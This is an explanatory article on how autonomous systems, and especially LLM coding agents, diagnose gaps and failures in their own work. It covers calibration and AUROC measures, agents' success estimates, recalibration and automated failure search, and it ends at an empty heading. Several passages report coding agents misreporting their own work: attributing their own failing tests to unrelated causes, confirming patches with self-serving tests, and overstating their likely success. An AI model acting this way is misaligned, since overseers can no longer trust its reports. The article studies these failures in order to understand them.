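# How autonomous systems detect gaps in their own knowledge and failures in their own work

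## What self-diagnosis means and why it is hard

In self-diagnosis, a system detects, locates and explains faults in its own knowledge, procedures or plans. The system may be a spacecraft, a robot, a program that manages servers, or a software agent that runs on a language model. All of these work for long stretches without anyone checking each step, so a fault the system misses can remain until something that depends on it breaks.

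A coding agent shows what self-diagnosis involves. Here, an agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, so that it can act over many steps. In the textbook account in *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026), an agent consists of the model and a harness, the software that builds the prompts, calls the tools and keeps the loop going. Suppose someone asks such an agent to stop a booking program from accepting overlapping reservations. The agent edits the code, writes a few tests, sees them pass, and must then judge whether its patch works.

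Suppose an agent's change to a reservation system is faulty. The agent may have a knowledge gap, such as assuming that a reservation ending at noon blocks one starting at noon when the project's rules allow both. Its procedure may be at fault if it ran only its new tests and not the project's existing ones, two of which now fail. Or its plan may be at fault if it set out to change only the web form, although reservations also arrive through a file import. Looking up the rule would not fix the file import, so the agent needs to know which kind of fault it has.

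Detecting the fault means establishing that the patch is wrong, and one double booking is enough for that. Locating it means finding the line of code, or the step in the agent's work, where things went wrong. Explaining it means stating the cause in a way that lets the agent predict other failures. Once the agent has the rule about end times, it can also find the calendar export where it made the same mistake.

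Coding agents already have trouble detecting their own mistakes. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) tested ten agents on 280 chains of 20 consecutive requests, drawn from the histories of 140 Python projects. Each request opened a fresh conversation on whatever code the agent had left behind. Hidden tests graded the work, but the agents didn't see the results. On average, the agents completed 95% of requests taken one at a time and 51% of the chains. They submitted work once their own tests passed, and when those tests had missed a mistake, the next request failed about twice as often. The models were also asked directly whether finished implementations were correct, and they answered correctly 53% of the time. Half of the implementations were correct, so guessing would have scored about 50%.

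### Monitoring and control

Psychologists divide metacognition, the assessment and regulation of one's own thinking, into monitoring and control. *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026) applies this distinction to language models. Monitoring produces a judgement about the work, such as how uncertain an answer is or whether a step has failed. Control changes what the system does next, by planning again, switching strategy, spending more effort or stopping.

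Coding agents seem to fail mostly at monitoring. In *FeatureArc*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) had ten agents extend a software feature in 2 to 10 stages, in one continuous session, without being told whether earlier stages had worked. In 94.9% of the stages that followed a failed stage, the agent never noticed the earlier error. It noticed the error in 50 stages and repaired it in 34 of those. Agents also fail at control. In 367 stages the agent's last test failed, and in 321 of these the agent attributed the failure to something unrelated or already present. It had run the same test on the starting code, which would have settled the question, in only 23.

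A badly chosen response to a correctly detected error destroyed the first Ariane 5 rocket on 4 June 1996. About 37 seconds into the flight, software in the unit that measures the rocket's attitude failed to convert a number from floating point to integer. As its specification required, the unit reported the error, stored the details and shut down its processor, which could not be restarted in flight. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) identifies the shutdown as the fatal decision and points out that the computers could have kept supplying their best estimates of attitude.

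### From self-testing hardware to language models

Built-in self-test is the oldest engineering form of self-diagnosis. A circuit or program inside the machine applies known inputs to a component and compares the outputs with the correct ones. Personal computers test their memory at start-up, medical devices repeat a shorter test at set intervals, and aircraft electronics use self-tests to show mechanics which unit to replace. The response to a fault, like the test, is often fixed in advance. For example, an anti-lock brake system that finds a broken wire reverts to ordinary braking.

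Such tests find the faults that their designers listed. Model-based diagnosis, a branch of artificial intelligence, instead compares a device's behaviour with a model of how the whole device should behave, then works out which faulty parts would explain any difference. In 2001 IBM applied self-diagnosis to large computer systems and called the approach autonomic computing. The aim was to build systems that configure, repair, tune and protect themselves under policies that people set. The design centres on a loop of four steps: monitor, analyse, plan and execute. In a group of web servers, for example, the monitor collects response times, and the analysis compares them with the target and identifies one server as slow. The plan is to move traffic away from that server and restart it. The executor does so, and the next readings show whether it helped.

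Researchers who study metacognition also ask how well a system's judgements about itself track its actual performance. The term "metacognition" has spread in work on language models since about 2023, but it has no agreed meaning. Liu and colleagues note that many papers use it whenever a model is prompted to reflect on an answer and revise it.

For the older systems, people defined what counts as correct before the system ran, using built-in tests, device models and response-time targets. A language-model coding agent given a request in plain English must work out much of that standard itself, and then writes both the patch and the tests from the same reading of the request. If it has misread the rule about end times, the patch will pass the tests even though both are wrong.

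### Why agreement with oneself is weak evidence

Bayes' rule shows how much a passed check should raise confidence in the work. After a pass, the odds that the work is right equal the prior odds multiplied by a ratio, the probability that the checker accepts right work divided by the probability that it accepts wrong work. Suppose a patch has a 70% chance of being right. Passing an independent test suite that accepts 95% of right patches and 10% of wrong ones raises that chance to about 96%. A checker that shares the agent's misreading may also accept 95% of right patches, but if it accepts 90% of wrong ones, its approval raises the chance only to about 71%.

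Wang and colleagues measured something close to the second figure. Stages that ended with the agent's own tests passing also passed the hidden tests 52.7% of the time, compared with 50.4% for all stages. Self-tests appear more reliable in *Done, But Still Working* (2026), which examined 893 runs of a Qwen model. But even under favourable conditions, where the agent had run the module or file that holds the hidden tests, a patch that passed was correct only 72% of the time.

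Software engineers met the same difficulty decades ago. They hoped to gain reliability by having separate people write the same program and putting the programs' outputs to a vote. If two versions each fail on one input in a thousand, and fail independently, both fail together on one in a million. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, by Knight and Leveson, reports a 1984 test of that independence. Students at two universities, told not to discuss the work, wrote 27 programs from one specification for a simple anti-missile system, and each program was run on a million random inputs. Individually the programs were excellent, and six never failed. But joint failures were far more frequent than independence would predict, and on some inputs eight of the 27 failed together. Identical copies are even more prone to joint failure. Ariane 5's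 backup attitude unit had the same hardware and software as the primary, and it shut down too.

Repeated runs of a single language model are less independent than separate programmers, but they are not identical copies. *VeriHarness* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared ten runs of Claude Opus 4.8 on tasks from banking, law and consulting. When all ten runs agreed on a value, it was wrong 34% of the time. Disagreement was informative, because at least one run had the correct answer for 74% of the disputed claims, although the most common answer was correct for only 47%.

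Errors in the work can carry over into the check in several ways. One is that the model sees the faulty work before it writes the check. Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, gave five models faulty programs to test. Tests that the models wrote after the faulty code caught about 14% of the faults, compared with 25% for tests they wrote independently of it. In *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (2026), only about 3% of the tests that models wrote from buggy code failed on the bug and passed on the corrected version. Errors can also carry over through the choice of test cases. *VerifierBench* (2026) describes agents that wrote a checker with an unjustified restriction, such as a limit on where in the code a fix may go, and then tried it only on solutions that respected the restriction. It calls this confirmatory self-testing,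 and more tests of the same kind would never have exposed the problem.

Some errors also leave few signs for a checker to find. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), omissions were the hardest errors for both people and models to detect, since the reader has to notice something that is absent. Errors made by more capable models can also be harder to catch. According to *Variation in Verification* (2025), strong models carry an early mistake through consistently, so it gets past checkers that would have caught a weaker model contradicting itself.

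A checker may accept a wrong answer because it shares the error or because it is lenient with all answers. In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) separated these explanations by having six open vision-language models answer questions about medical images. Each model then judged wrong answers from all six, without being told which model had produced them. The models were lenient, accepting 71.0% of their own wrong answers on average. But after adjustment for each judge's leniency and for how convincing each model's errors were in general, the odds of accepting a wrong answer were still 2.3 to 8.5 times higher when the judge had produced it. These were small models on a visual task, so the size of the effect may not carry over to the best coding agents.

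### What can break the circle

The most direct remedy is a verifier that checks correctness without relying on the system's own opinion, such as a proof checker or a test suite that someone else wrote. Cuadron and Gupta used the least informative verifier they could. After each failed request, the agent received only a message that verification had failed and one chance to repair the error. Chain completion rose from 51% to 59%, but more than half of the errors survived the repair round because the message did not locate the fault. For the two models that went through repeated rounds, naming the failing tests once helped about as much as three messages saying only that verification had failed.

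The checker can also see different material from what the system had while working. Tests written without sight of the code, which have a higher catch rate, are one example. Removing material is not always enough. When Jin and colleagues hid the earlier wrong answer and had the model solve the problem again, it gave the same or a compatible wrong answer in 79.0% of cases. Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, found that a review in a fresh session beat a second review in the original session but did not reliably beat a single review, and withdrew an earlier, stronger claim. New evidence seems to help more than a fresh start. Zhang and colleagues had the same model check its ten runs in separate contexts, with tools to trace claims back to source files, and the revised result scored about 6 points above a single run.

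Different models tend to make different errors. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) tested 37 models on nine benchmarks and found that checking across model families improved results more than self-checking did, though the benefit shrank as the two models' solutions became more alike. In *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (2026), self-review rejected 35% of answers that were already correct, and only a reviewer from another family produced a significant gain. Results for code review by newer models are less encouraging. When Cuadron and Gupta had ten models review one another's implementations, the lenient ones accepted 77–95% of the wrong code and the strict ones rejected 41–58% of the correct code, likely because a second model reading the same code gets no new information about how it behaves.

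Machines in the physical world can also take measurements. Engineers could have tested the Ariane 5 attitude unit by feeding it simulated accelerometer signals from the predicted flight while a turntable imitated the rocket's rotation. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board concluded that this test would have exposed the software fault. But a system's assumptions still affect how it interprets measurements. The software that failed was an alignment routine left running after lift-off. Its calculations assumed that the rocket was stationary, so it treated the rocket's motion as sensor error.

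### Measures

Suppose an agent states, for each of ten patches, the probability that the patch works, and hidden tests then settle the matter.

| Stated probability | Patches | Worked | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 60% | 5 | 2 | 3 |

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. To compute the calibration error, we group the patches by stated probability, find the gap in each group between that probability and the share that worked, and average the gaps, weighted by group size. Here the gaps are 0.90 − 0.80 = 0.10 and 0.60 − 0.40 = 0.20, and the calibration error is 0.15. Both gaps reflect overconfidence, which is more common in agents than underconfidence.

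The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 for success and 0 for failure, so a perfect score is 0. The score for the ten patches is (4 × 0.01 + 1 × 0.81 + 2 × 0.16 + 3 × 0.36) / 10 = 0.225. An agent that stated the overall success rate of 60% every time would score 0.24, so these stated probabilities add little information beyond that rate.

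AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures discrimination, the ability to give successes higher scores than failures. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen success has a higher score than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting half. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance level, and 1 is perfect. For example, six successes and four failures make 24 pairs. If the success scores higher in 12 pairs and ties in 10, the AUROC is (12 + 5) / 24 = 0.71.

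Good calibration does not guarantee good discrimination, or vice versa. Suppose an agent succeeds on 60% of its tasks. If it assigns 60% confidence to every task, its calibration error is zero but its AUROC is 0.5, so its confidence scores are useless for choosing which patch to inspect. If it instead assigns 99% to every success and 98% to every failure, its AUROC is perfect but its calibration error is about 0.40.

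Many checks return only a verdict. If the agent flags every patch below 75% as faulty, it flags three of the four faulty patches and misses one, a miss rate of 25%. It also flags two of the six working patches, a false alarm rate of 33%. A higher threshold would reduce misses but increase false alarms. Papers on verifiers often treat acceptance as the positive result, so Lu and colleagues use "false positive" for a wrong solution that the checker accepts, which is a miss in fault detection. They also define verifier gain as the share of accepted work that is right minus the share of all work that is right, here 80% − 60% = 20 points.

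How far to trust an alarm depends on how common faults are, as well as on these two rates. If 40 of 1,000 patches were faulty, the same rates would produce 30 correct alarms and 320 false ones.

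## Asking an agent how likely it is to succeed

An agent can estimate its chance of success before it starts a task, while it works or after it finishes. An early estimate may be the most useful, because the agent has not yet used any time or compute on the task and someone can still give the work to a stronger agent or a person.

### Where an estimate comes from

The simplest way to estimate an agent's chance of success is to ask the agent. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) showed models a programming problem, told them not to solve it yet, warned that failing it later would have very serious consequences, and asked them to reply with only their chance of success as a percentage.

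Token probabilities provide an estimate that does not depend on the model's stated confidence. A language model writes in small units called tokens and assigns a probability to every candidate for the next token. If the tokens it chose had low probabilities, the model was unsure what to write. Perplexity combines these probabilities into one number. For example, a text in which each chosen token had a probability of 1/4 has a perplexity of 4. The method needs access to the full probabilities, which closed models do not provide.

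Measuring agreement among samples works on any model. The agent attempts the same task several times, and the share of matching answers is used as its confidence. This multiplies the compute needed, and the answers can't be compared until the runs finish, so the estimate comes too late to help decide whether to start the task.

*Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu et al., 2026) compared these methods on agents that searched the web to answer hard questions. Stated confidence at the final step did best overall, with a mean AUROC of 0.85 across five open models and three benchmarks. For GLM-4.7 on one browsing benchmark, stated confidence scored 0.92, compared with 0.84 for the best agreement measure and 0.82 for perplexity. Agreement scored highest only on a set of expert exam questions.

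Researchers can also predict success without asking the agent. *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (2026) trains a probe, a simple classifier that uses the model's internal state when it chooses an action to predict whether the task will succeed. *Agent psychometrics* (Ge, Kryvosheieva and Girit, 2026) extends item response theory, which test designers use to estimate test-takers' ability and questions' difficulty. The extended method predicts success on a coding task from features of the problem statement, the code, the tests and the reference solution.

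Earlier research on self-prediction dealt with questions that have short answers. In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues introduced P(IK), the "probability that I know", and showed that language models can predict which questions they will answer correctly. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to P(IS), the "probability that I succeed", which is the probability that an agent built on a given model completes a given task, given the information available when someone asks. Unlike recalling the capital of France, fixing a bug takes a series of edits, commands and test runs, any of which can go wrong. The available information also grows during the task, from a description at the start to a finished patch at the end.

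### Estimates before, during and after the work

Kaddour and colleagues measured P(IS) on 100 random tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of software changes that average 107 lines across about four files. GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 attempted the tasks. Separate agents, each running on the same model as the agent it assessed, then estimated the chance of success. They could read files and the version history but could not run the tests.

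One of these agents saw only the task and the original code. Another saw the partial trajectory after 25%, 50% and 75% of the steps, and a third reviewed the finished patch. A fourth also reviewed the finished patch, but was prompted to look for bugs before estimating the chance of success.

| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |
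| Overestimate before the work | 35 points | 77 points | 37 points |
| Overestimate after the work | 39 points | 55 points | 34 points |
| Overestimate after looking for bugs | 26 points | 40 points | 20 points |
| AUROC before the work | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| AUROC after the work | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| AUROC after looking for bugs | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

All three models were heavily overconfident. After the work was done, the GPT reviewers predicted 73% success, the Gemini reviewers 77% and the Claude reviewers 61%. Gemini's advance estimates averaged 99%, which left almost no room to separate easy tasks from hard ones. Across all models and methods, agents gave 62% of the failures a success probability of at least 70%, but only 11% of the successes a probability below 30%.

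In all three models, the advance estimates ranked tasks slightly better than the ordinary reviews did, although the reviewers had more information, but the samples are too small to establish a difference. For GPT, the 95% interval for AUROC runs from 0.50 to 0.75 before the work and from 0.46 to 0.70 after it. For Claude, it runs from 0.49 to 0.78 before and from 0.42 to 0.67 after.

Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch anchors the reviewer's judgement. One task involved a new dark-mode setting for the web browser qutebrowser. Before starting, the agent estimated a 45% chance of success because it could not look up the setting's exact name in the underlying browser engine. The reviewer saw sensible-looking code and estimated 82%, but the patch failed.

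Confidence fell during the work. Claude's average estimate went from 58% at the first checkpoint to 37% and then 17%, which was below its actual success rate. GPT's went from 67% to 47%. The drop did little to distinguish successes from failures, because average confidence in the runs that later succeeded stayed within five points of average confidence in the runs that failed. Claude's confidence fell slightly more on successes (46 points) than on failures (38 points). Gemini was a partial exception, with its AUROC rising from 0.49 to 0.64.

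Barkan and colleagues often found the opposite drift when the working agent estimated its own chance of success. Ten OpenAI and Anthropic models worked on 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, another set of software repairs, and gave a new estimate after each of up to 70 tool calls. Every Claude Sonnet model became more overconfident as it worked, and only GPT-4o became substantially less so. The Sonnet models' confidence rose quickly on tasks they eventually solved and more slowly on tasks they eventually failed, so their AUROC rose early but later fell below its starting value. Only four of the ten models ranked tasks significantly better after submitting their work than at the first step, and reasoning models did no better than the others.

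On web research, Li and colleagues found that no measure had a mean AUROC above 0.60 at the halfway point. They attribute this to path switching, in which an agent drops one line of search for another, so its confidence at the halfway point is often about an approach it later abandons. Agents working at a command line switch less often because their earlier actions have changed files and settings. On such tasks, three models had AUROCs of 0.66 to 0.78 at the halfway point and 0.79 to 0.87 at the end.

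These final values are much higher than those of Kaddour and colleagues' reviewers. The command-line agents had run their own commands and seen the output, while the reviewers could only read. That probably explains part of the gap, although the models and tasks also differed.

### Asking for bugs

Kaddour and colleagues got the best calibration on finished patches when they prompted agents to look for bugs. Calibration error fell from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude. The average review took 23 steps instead of 13 and cost $0.52 instead of $0.23.

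In one case, a failed patch for the book catalogue OpenLibrary had added an identifier to the list of fields that the program fetches. The ordinary reviewer gave the patch an 85% chance of success. The reviewer looking for bugs noticed that a later function would still omit the identifier from the response, and gave it a 25% chance.

When an agent fails most of its tasks, subtracting the same amount from every estimate improves calibration without using any information about the individual tasks. Kaddour and colleagues therefore compared how much the prompt lowered confidence in working patches and in faulty ones. An agent that was detecting faults would lose more confidence in the faulty patches. GPT's confidence fell by 11 points for working patches and 12 for faulty ones, so the prompt had lowered its estimates almost uniformly. Claude's fell by 8 and 16 points, and Gemini's by 5 and 18,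 but neither of these differences was statistically significant.

Prompting the models to look for bugs also made them less likely to agree on a wrong prediction. If estimates of 50% or more count as predictions of success, all three models made the same prediction in advance for 87% of the tasks, but only 13% of these shared predictions were correct. Gemini predicted success almost every time, so nearly all of the shared predictions must have been of success, and someone who polled the three models before assigning a task would have been falsely reassured. When the models looked for bugs, they agreed on 44% of the tasks and were right in 38% of those cases.

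Favouritism towards their own work does not explain the agents' overconfidence. In a small test on 25 cases, GPT rated its own patches 23 points higher than Gemini's, but Gemini rated GPT's patches 19 points higher than its own. Average estimates exceeded the success rate whichever model wrote the patches and whichever rated them.

Liu and colleagues list several possible causes of overconfidence in language models, including training on human feedback and the rarity of failures and expressions of uncertainty in training data. Longer tasks may also contribute.

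### Newer models

More capable models do not reliably give better estimates. Barkan and colleagues tested models on 1,140 short Python problems and found that more capable Claude models tended to be less overconfident, but they saw no such trend among GPT or Llama models.

*Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) compared a large open model, GLM-5.2, with two small ones, Tmax-9B and Qwen3.5-9B, on two sets of command-line tasks. GLM-5.2 overestimated its success rate by 13 points on one set and 15 on the other, Tmax-9B by 22 and 24, and Qwen3.5-9B by 38 and 41. On one task involving authentication for a network connection, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.5-9B both predicted an 88% chance of success. GLM-5.2 solved it in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none.

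Some stronger agents are still unreliable at assessing their work after finishing it. In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) asked Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 to rebuild programs from their compiled versions and then predict their own scores on hidden tests. Both overestimated their scores by about 20 points on average, and their predictions correlated only weakly with the actual scores.

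Open mathematical problems are a harder test because they have no known answer for a model to remember. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of resolving. An audit removed 13, including some that already had published solutions and some with no clear true-or-false statement. The model's average estimate for the remaining 87 was 61.7%. It resolved nine, or 10.3%, with computer-checked proofs.

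The model's estimates had a Brier score of 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have gotten by answering 50% every time. But their AUROC was 0.714, so they were still useful for choosing which problems to try. The model resolved 4 of the 17 conjectures to which it gave at least a 75% chance of success, and 5 of the other 70.

High estimates often reflected a real mathematical structure that the model could exploit. Its typical mistake was to treat a plausible reduction of the problem as nearly a proof. The model gave its only 90% estimate to a problem that it reduced to inequalities it could not prove. The AUROC is imprecise because there were only nine successes, several of them on linked problems. The result applies only to problems that the model had selected as promising.

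### Deciding whether to attempt a task

Suppose an agent gains 1 for each success, loses 1 for each failure and gets 0 for declining. If its chance of success is *p*, the expected gain from an attempt is

*p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × (−1) = 2*p* − 1.

The agent should therefore attempt the task when *p* is above 50%. An agent that predicts a 73% chance of success, as the GPT reviewers did on average, has an expected gain of 0.46 per task by its own estimate. If it succeeds only 35% of the time, it loses an average of 0.30 per task.

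An attempt is worthwhile when the probability of success, *p*, exceeds *L* / (*G* + *L*), where *G* is the gain from success and *L* is the loss from failure. For example, if the gain is 5 and the loss is 1, the agent needs a chance of success above about 17%.

Barkan and colleagues offered each model a sequence of nine contracts, which it could accept or decline. Each contract was to write a Python function, with $1 for correct code and a $1 penalty for incorrect code. The models could solve half the tasks, so accepting everything would earn nothing on average, while a model with perfect foresight would earn an average of $0.50 per contract offered. After each contract it accepted, the model learned whether its code had passed, and it could see the whole history throughout.

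Some models learned from this experience. Claude Sonnet 3.5 accepted far fewer contracts as failures accumulated. By the fifth it was accepting about half, the ideal proportion, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 changed little, and its profit stayed near zero. No model fully corrected its overconfidence, and all of them still predicted success rates above 50% after failing half the tasks in the sequence.

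The models' decisions were approximately rational given their own estimates. Each accepted contracts when its estimate was above a fairly consistent threshold. At that threshold, the model should value the gamble and its current wealth *w* equally:

*p* × *u*(*w* + 1) + (1 − *p*) × *u*(*w* − 1) = *u*(*w*),

where *u* is the value it places on wealth. If each dollar has the same value, *p* is 50%. The models' thresholds implied risk aversion, meaning that they demanded better odds than that. This explains how Sonnet 3.5's acceptance rate could fall sharply while its stated confidence fell only a little.

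Poor estimates therefore limited the models' profits more than poor reasoning about the gamble did. Better estimates could also do harm, by helping an agent carrying out a cyberattack avoid the attempts most likely to fail and expose it.

### What recalibration repairs

Recalibration corrects estimates using the results of past tasks. A common method, Platt scaling, fits an S-shaped curve that turns each raw score *s* into a corrected probability:

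corrected probability = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(*as* + *b*)</sup>).

Fitting sets *a* and *b* so that the corrected probabilities match the observed outcomes as closely as possible. When Kaddour and colleagues applied Platt scaling to GPT's ordinary reviews, the calibration error fell from 0.42 to 0.01. Prompting GPT to look for bugs had reduced the error only to 0.30, at about twice the cost per review.

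Recalibration does not improve the ranking. As long as *a* is positive, a task with a higher raw score also has a higher corrected score. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it stays the same, as Li and colleagues point out. GPT's AUROC, for example, would remain 0.58.

An invented example shows when recalibration helps. Two agents each face 100 tasks, of which they can complete 35, and both estimate their chance of success at 73% on average. The first agent states 73% for every task. Recalibration lowers each estimate to 35%, so the agent declines every task. It avoids the loss of 30 but earns nothing, because its estimates contain no information about which 35 tasks it can complete.

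The second agent estimates an 85% chance of success on 40 tasks and can complete 24 of them. It estimates 65% on the other 60 and can complete 11. Its AUROC is 0.72. Before recalibration, both estimates are above 50%, so this agent also attempts everything and loses 30. Recalibration changes 85% to 60% and 65% to 18%. The agent now attempts only the first group and gains 8, from 24 successes and 16 failures.

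| Policy | Attempts | Successes | Failures | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either agent, before recalibration | 100 | 35 | 65 | −30 |
| First agent, after recalibration | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Second agent, after recalibration | 40 | 24 | 16 | +8 |
| Perfect foresight | 35 | 35 | 0 | +35 |

Sonnet 3.5 improved in much the same way as the second agent. Its AUROC did not rise over the nine contracts, so it got no better at telling which ones it would succeed at, but it made better use of the ability it already had by accepting fewer of them.

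For the mathematical conjectures, the usefulness of ranking problems by their chance of success depends on how much a solution is worth relative to a failed attempt. If a solution earned 1 point and a failure lost 1, attempting even the 17 most promising problems would produce a net loss, since the model resolved only 4 of them. If a solution earned 5 points, attempting only those 17 would gain 7 points overall, while attempting all 87 would lose 33.

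Recalibration also depends on future tasks resembling past ones. In Suvarna and colleagues' tests, all three models gave lower estimates on the harder benchmark, but their success rates fell further, so overconfidence grew by 2 to 3 points. A correction based on the easier benchmark would probably have left the estimates for the harder one somewhat too high.

Improving discrimination requires new information or a different model. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained a small agent to state better probabilities while it played a text-based household game. The reward for a stated probability *c* was 1 minus the squared error that the Brier score averages. When the true chance of success is *p*, the expected squared error is

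*p*(1 − *c*)² + (1 − *p*)*c*² = (*c* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*).

The agent cannot change the last term, so it does best by stating *c* = *p*.

Training reduced the calibration error from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12, depending on the version of the reward. Much of this improvement came from learning the base rate. Average confidence fell from 48% to between 8% and 16%, closer to the 6% of steps that belonged to successful runs. Discrimination improved less, with the AUROC over the first three steps rising from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79.

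Hathidara also distinguished recognising a hard task, which helps an agent decide whether to begin, from recognising a bad attempt, which helps it decide whether to start over. Training mostly improved the ranking of tasks. For repeated attempts at the same task, AUROC was 0.61 before training and between 0.59 and 0.66 afterwards, with no significant improvement. In a second game, training did improve the ranking of attempts in the early steps.

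### Self-confidence scores for robots and other planners

Many robots choose actions with an explicit planner, which can be examined in more detail than a stated percentage. A common type of planner uses a Markov decision process, which describes a task by its possible states, the available actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and the rewards. A solver then computes a policy, a rule that selects an action in each state.

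Factorized machine self-confidence scores different parts of this process separately. In an older approach, experts had to assign confidence values to every scenario in advance. *Factorized Machine Self-Confidence for Decision-Making Agents* (2018) describes how a planner can generate the scores itself, and *A Factor-Based Framework for Decision-Making Competency Self-Assessment* (2022) notes that setting up and solving the task already provides the necessary information. *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* (Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) defines five factors and shows how to compute two of them, solver quality and expected outcome.

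| Factor | What it scores | Basis for the score |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment with user intent | Whether the planner's goals match what the user wants | Agreement with the user's ranking of possible behaviours |
| Model and data validity | Whether the planner's model fits the real world | Fit between predicted and observed events |
| Solver quality | Whether the solver's approximations suit the task | Comparison with a minimum acceptable quality, using a model that predicts performance |
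| Expected outcome | Whether the policy is likely to produce acceptable results | Simulated results compared with a required standard |
| Past experience | How well the system has done on similar tasks | Records of earlier performance |

To compute the expected-outcome score, the planner simulates its policy many times and records a result *z* for each run, such as the total reward. An evaluator sets the minimum acceptable result, *z*\*. The planner then calculates two averages over all the runs. *U* is the average amount by which results exceed the standard, counting results below it as zero. *D* is the average shortfall, counting results above the standard as zero. In the simplest version, the score is

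(*U* − *D*) / (*U* + *D*).

A score of 1 means complete confidence in meeting the standard, −1 means none, and 0 means that expected gains and shortfalls balance.

A delivery robot with a deadline arrives 5 minutes early in eight of ten simulated runs and 30 minutes late in the other two. With the deadline as the standard, *U* is (8 × 5) / 10 = 4 and *D* is (2 × 30) / 10 = 6. The score is (4 − 6) / (4 + 6) = −0.2, although the robot is on time in 80% of the runs. If the customer will accept a delay of up to 10 minutes, the same runs give a *U* of 12 and a *D* of 4, so the score rises to +0.5.

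If a task has only two results, worth +1 and −1, and the standard is 0, then *U* equals *p* and *D* equals 1 − *p*. The score is then 2*p* − 1, which equals the expected gain in the attempt-or-decline calculation. When results vary in size, the score also reflects how bad the failures are, unlike a probability of success.

The planner's score shares a weakness with a language model's stated confidence, because both depend on what the system assumes about the task. If the robot's map shows a bridge that has since closed, the simulated runs will cross it, and the expected-outcome score may be high for a route that no longer exists. The model-validity factor is meant to detect that error. Israelsen and colleagues discuss possible approaches to this factor but do not provide a worked-out computation.

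## Testing for gaps in knowledge and skill

A confidence estimate applies only to a task that someone has already given the system, so it can't reveal a gap that no task has touched. It misleads most when the system firmly believes something false. A delivery robot whose map still shows a closed bridge as open has no reason to doubt the map. Finding such a gap requires asking the system a question and comparing its answer with a correct one from outside the system. Agents rarely make this comparison themselves. In *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026) sorted the failures of research agents on 100 tasks into 45 patterns and concluded that the agents lack a habit of checking what they produced against what they found.

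Suppose the owner of the reservation program wants to know where the coding agent's knowledge of dates and times is weak. The owner has a generator, usually another language model, write questions with checkable answers. One question might be how many hours pass between 1 a.m. and 4 a.m. in New York on the night the clocks go forward (two). A verifier compares each of the agent's answers with a reference answer, which the tester holds to be correct. The tester then groups the wrong answers by the mistake behind them, such as ignoring clock changes. Finally, the tester retests the agent with new questions that should trigger the same mistake, perhaps about the autumn change in London. Unlike a check on a finished patch, these tests assess what the agent can do across a whole domain.

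### How ProbeLLM searches for failures

A fixed benchmark covers only what its designers thought of. *ProbeLLM* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that instead chooses each question based on earlier results. It starts with benchmark questions that the model under test gets wrong. Each question becomes a node in a tree, stored with its reference answer, the model's answer and the verdict. The program grows the tree by writing new questions from old ones, using a version of Monte Carlo tree search, a method best known from game-playing programs.

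The program can search for the target's failures in two ways. The broad search finds new areas of failure. The program groups the questions asked so far by topic, shows the generator one typical question from each group and asks for a question on a different topic. The local search collects more cases in an area already found. The generator takes a question the target failed and makes small changes, such as swapping a name or a quantity, to see whether the target fails on the altered versions too.

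Before each new question, the program chooses between the two searches and then moves down the chosen tree, fork by fork, to a node with room for another question. It always takes the option with the highest score:

score = *f* / *n* + *w* × √(ln *N* / *n*).

Here *n* is the number of tests in the branch, *f* is the number the target failed, and *N* is the number of times the search has visited the parent node. The first term favours branches that have produced failures, and the second, weighted by *w*, favours branches with few tests.

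Suppose *w* is 0.5 and the search has visited the parent 20 times. One branch has 8 failures in 12 tests and another has 2 in 4:

8/12 + 0.5 × √(ln 20 / 12) ≈ 0.67 + 0.25 = 0.92

2/4 + 0.5 × √(ln 20 / 4) ≈ 0.50 + 0.43 = 0.93

The search picks the second branch, although its failure rate is lower, because four tests are too few to estimate that rate well. If the target answers the next question correctly, the branch's score drops to about 0.79 and the search returns to the first branch. If the target fails, the score rises to about 0.99 and the search stays on the second branch.

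The generator can search the web and run Python code, among other tools, to write the question and establish its answer. If the code crashes, the generator receives the error message and can retry up to three times before the program discards the question. The target then answers the question, a judge model compares its answer with the reference answer, and the program updates the counts along the path it took.

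### From failures to failure modes

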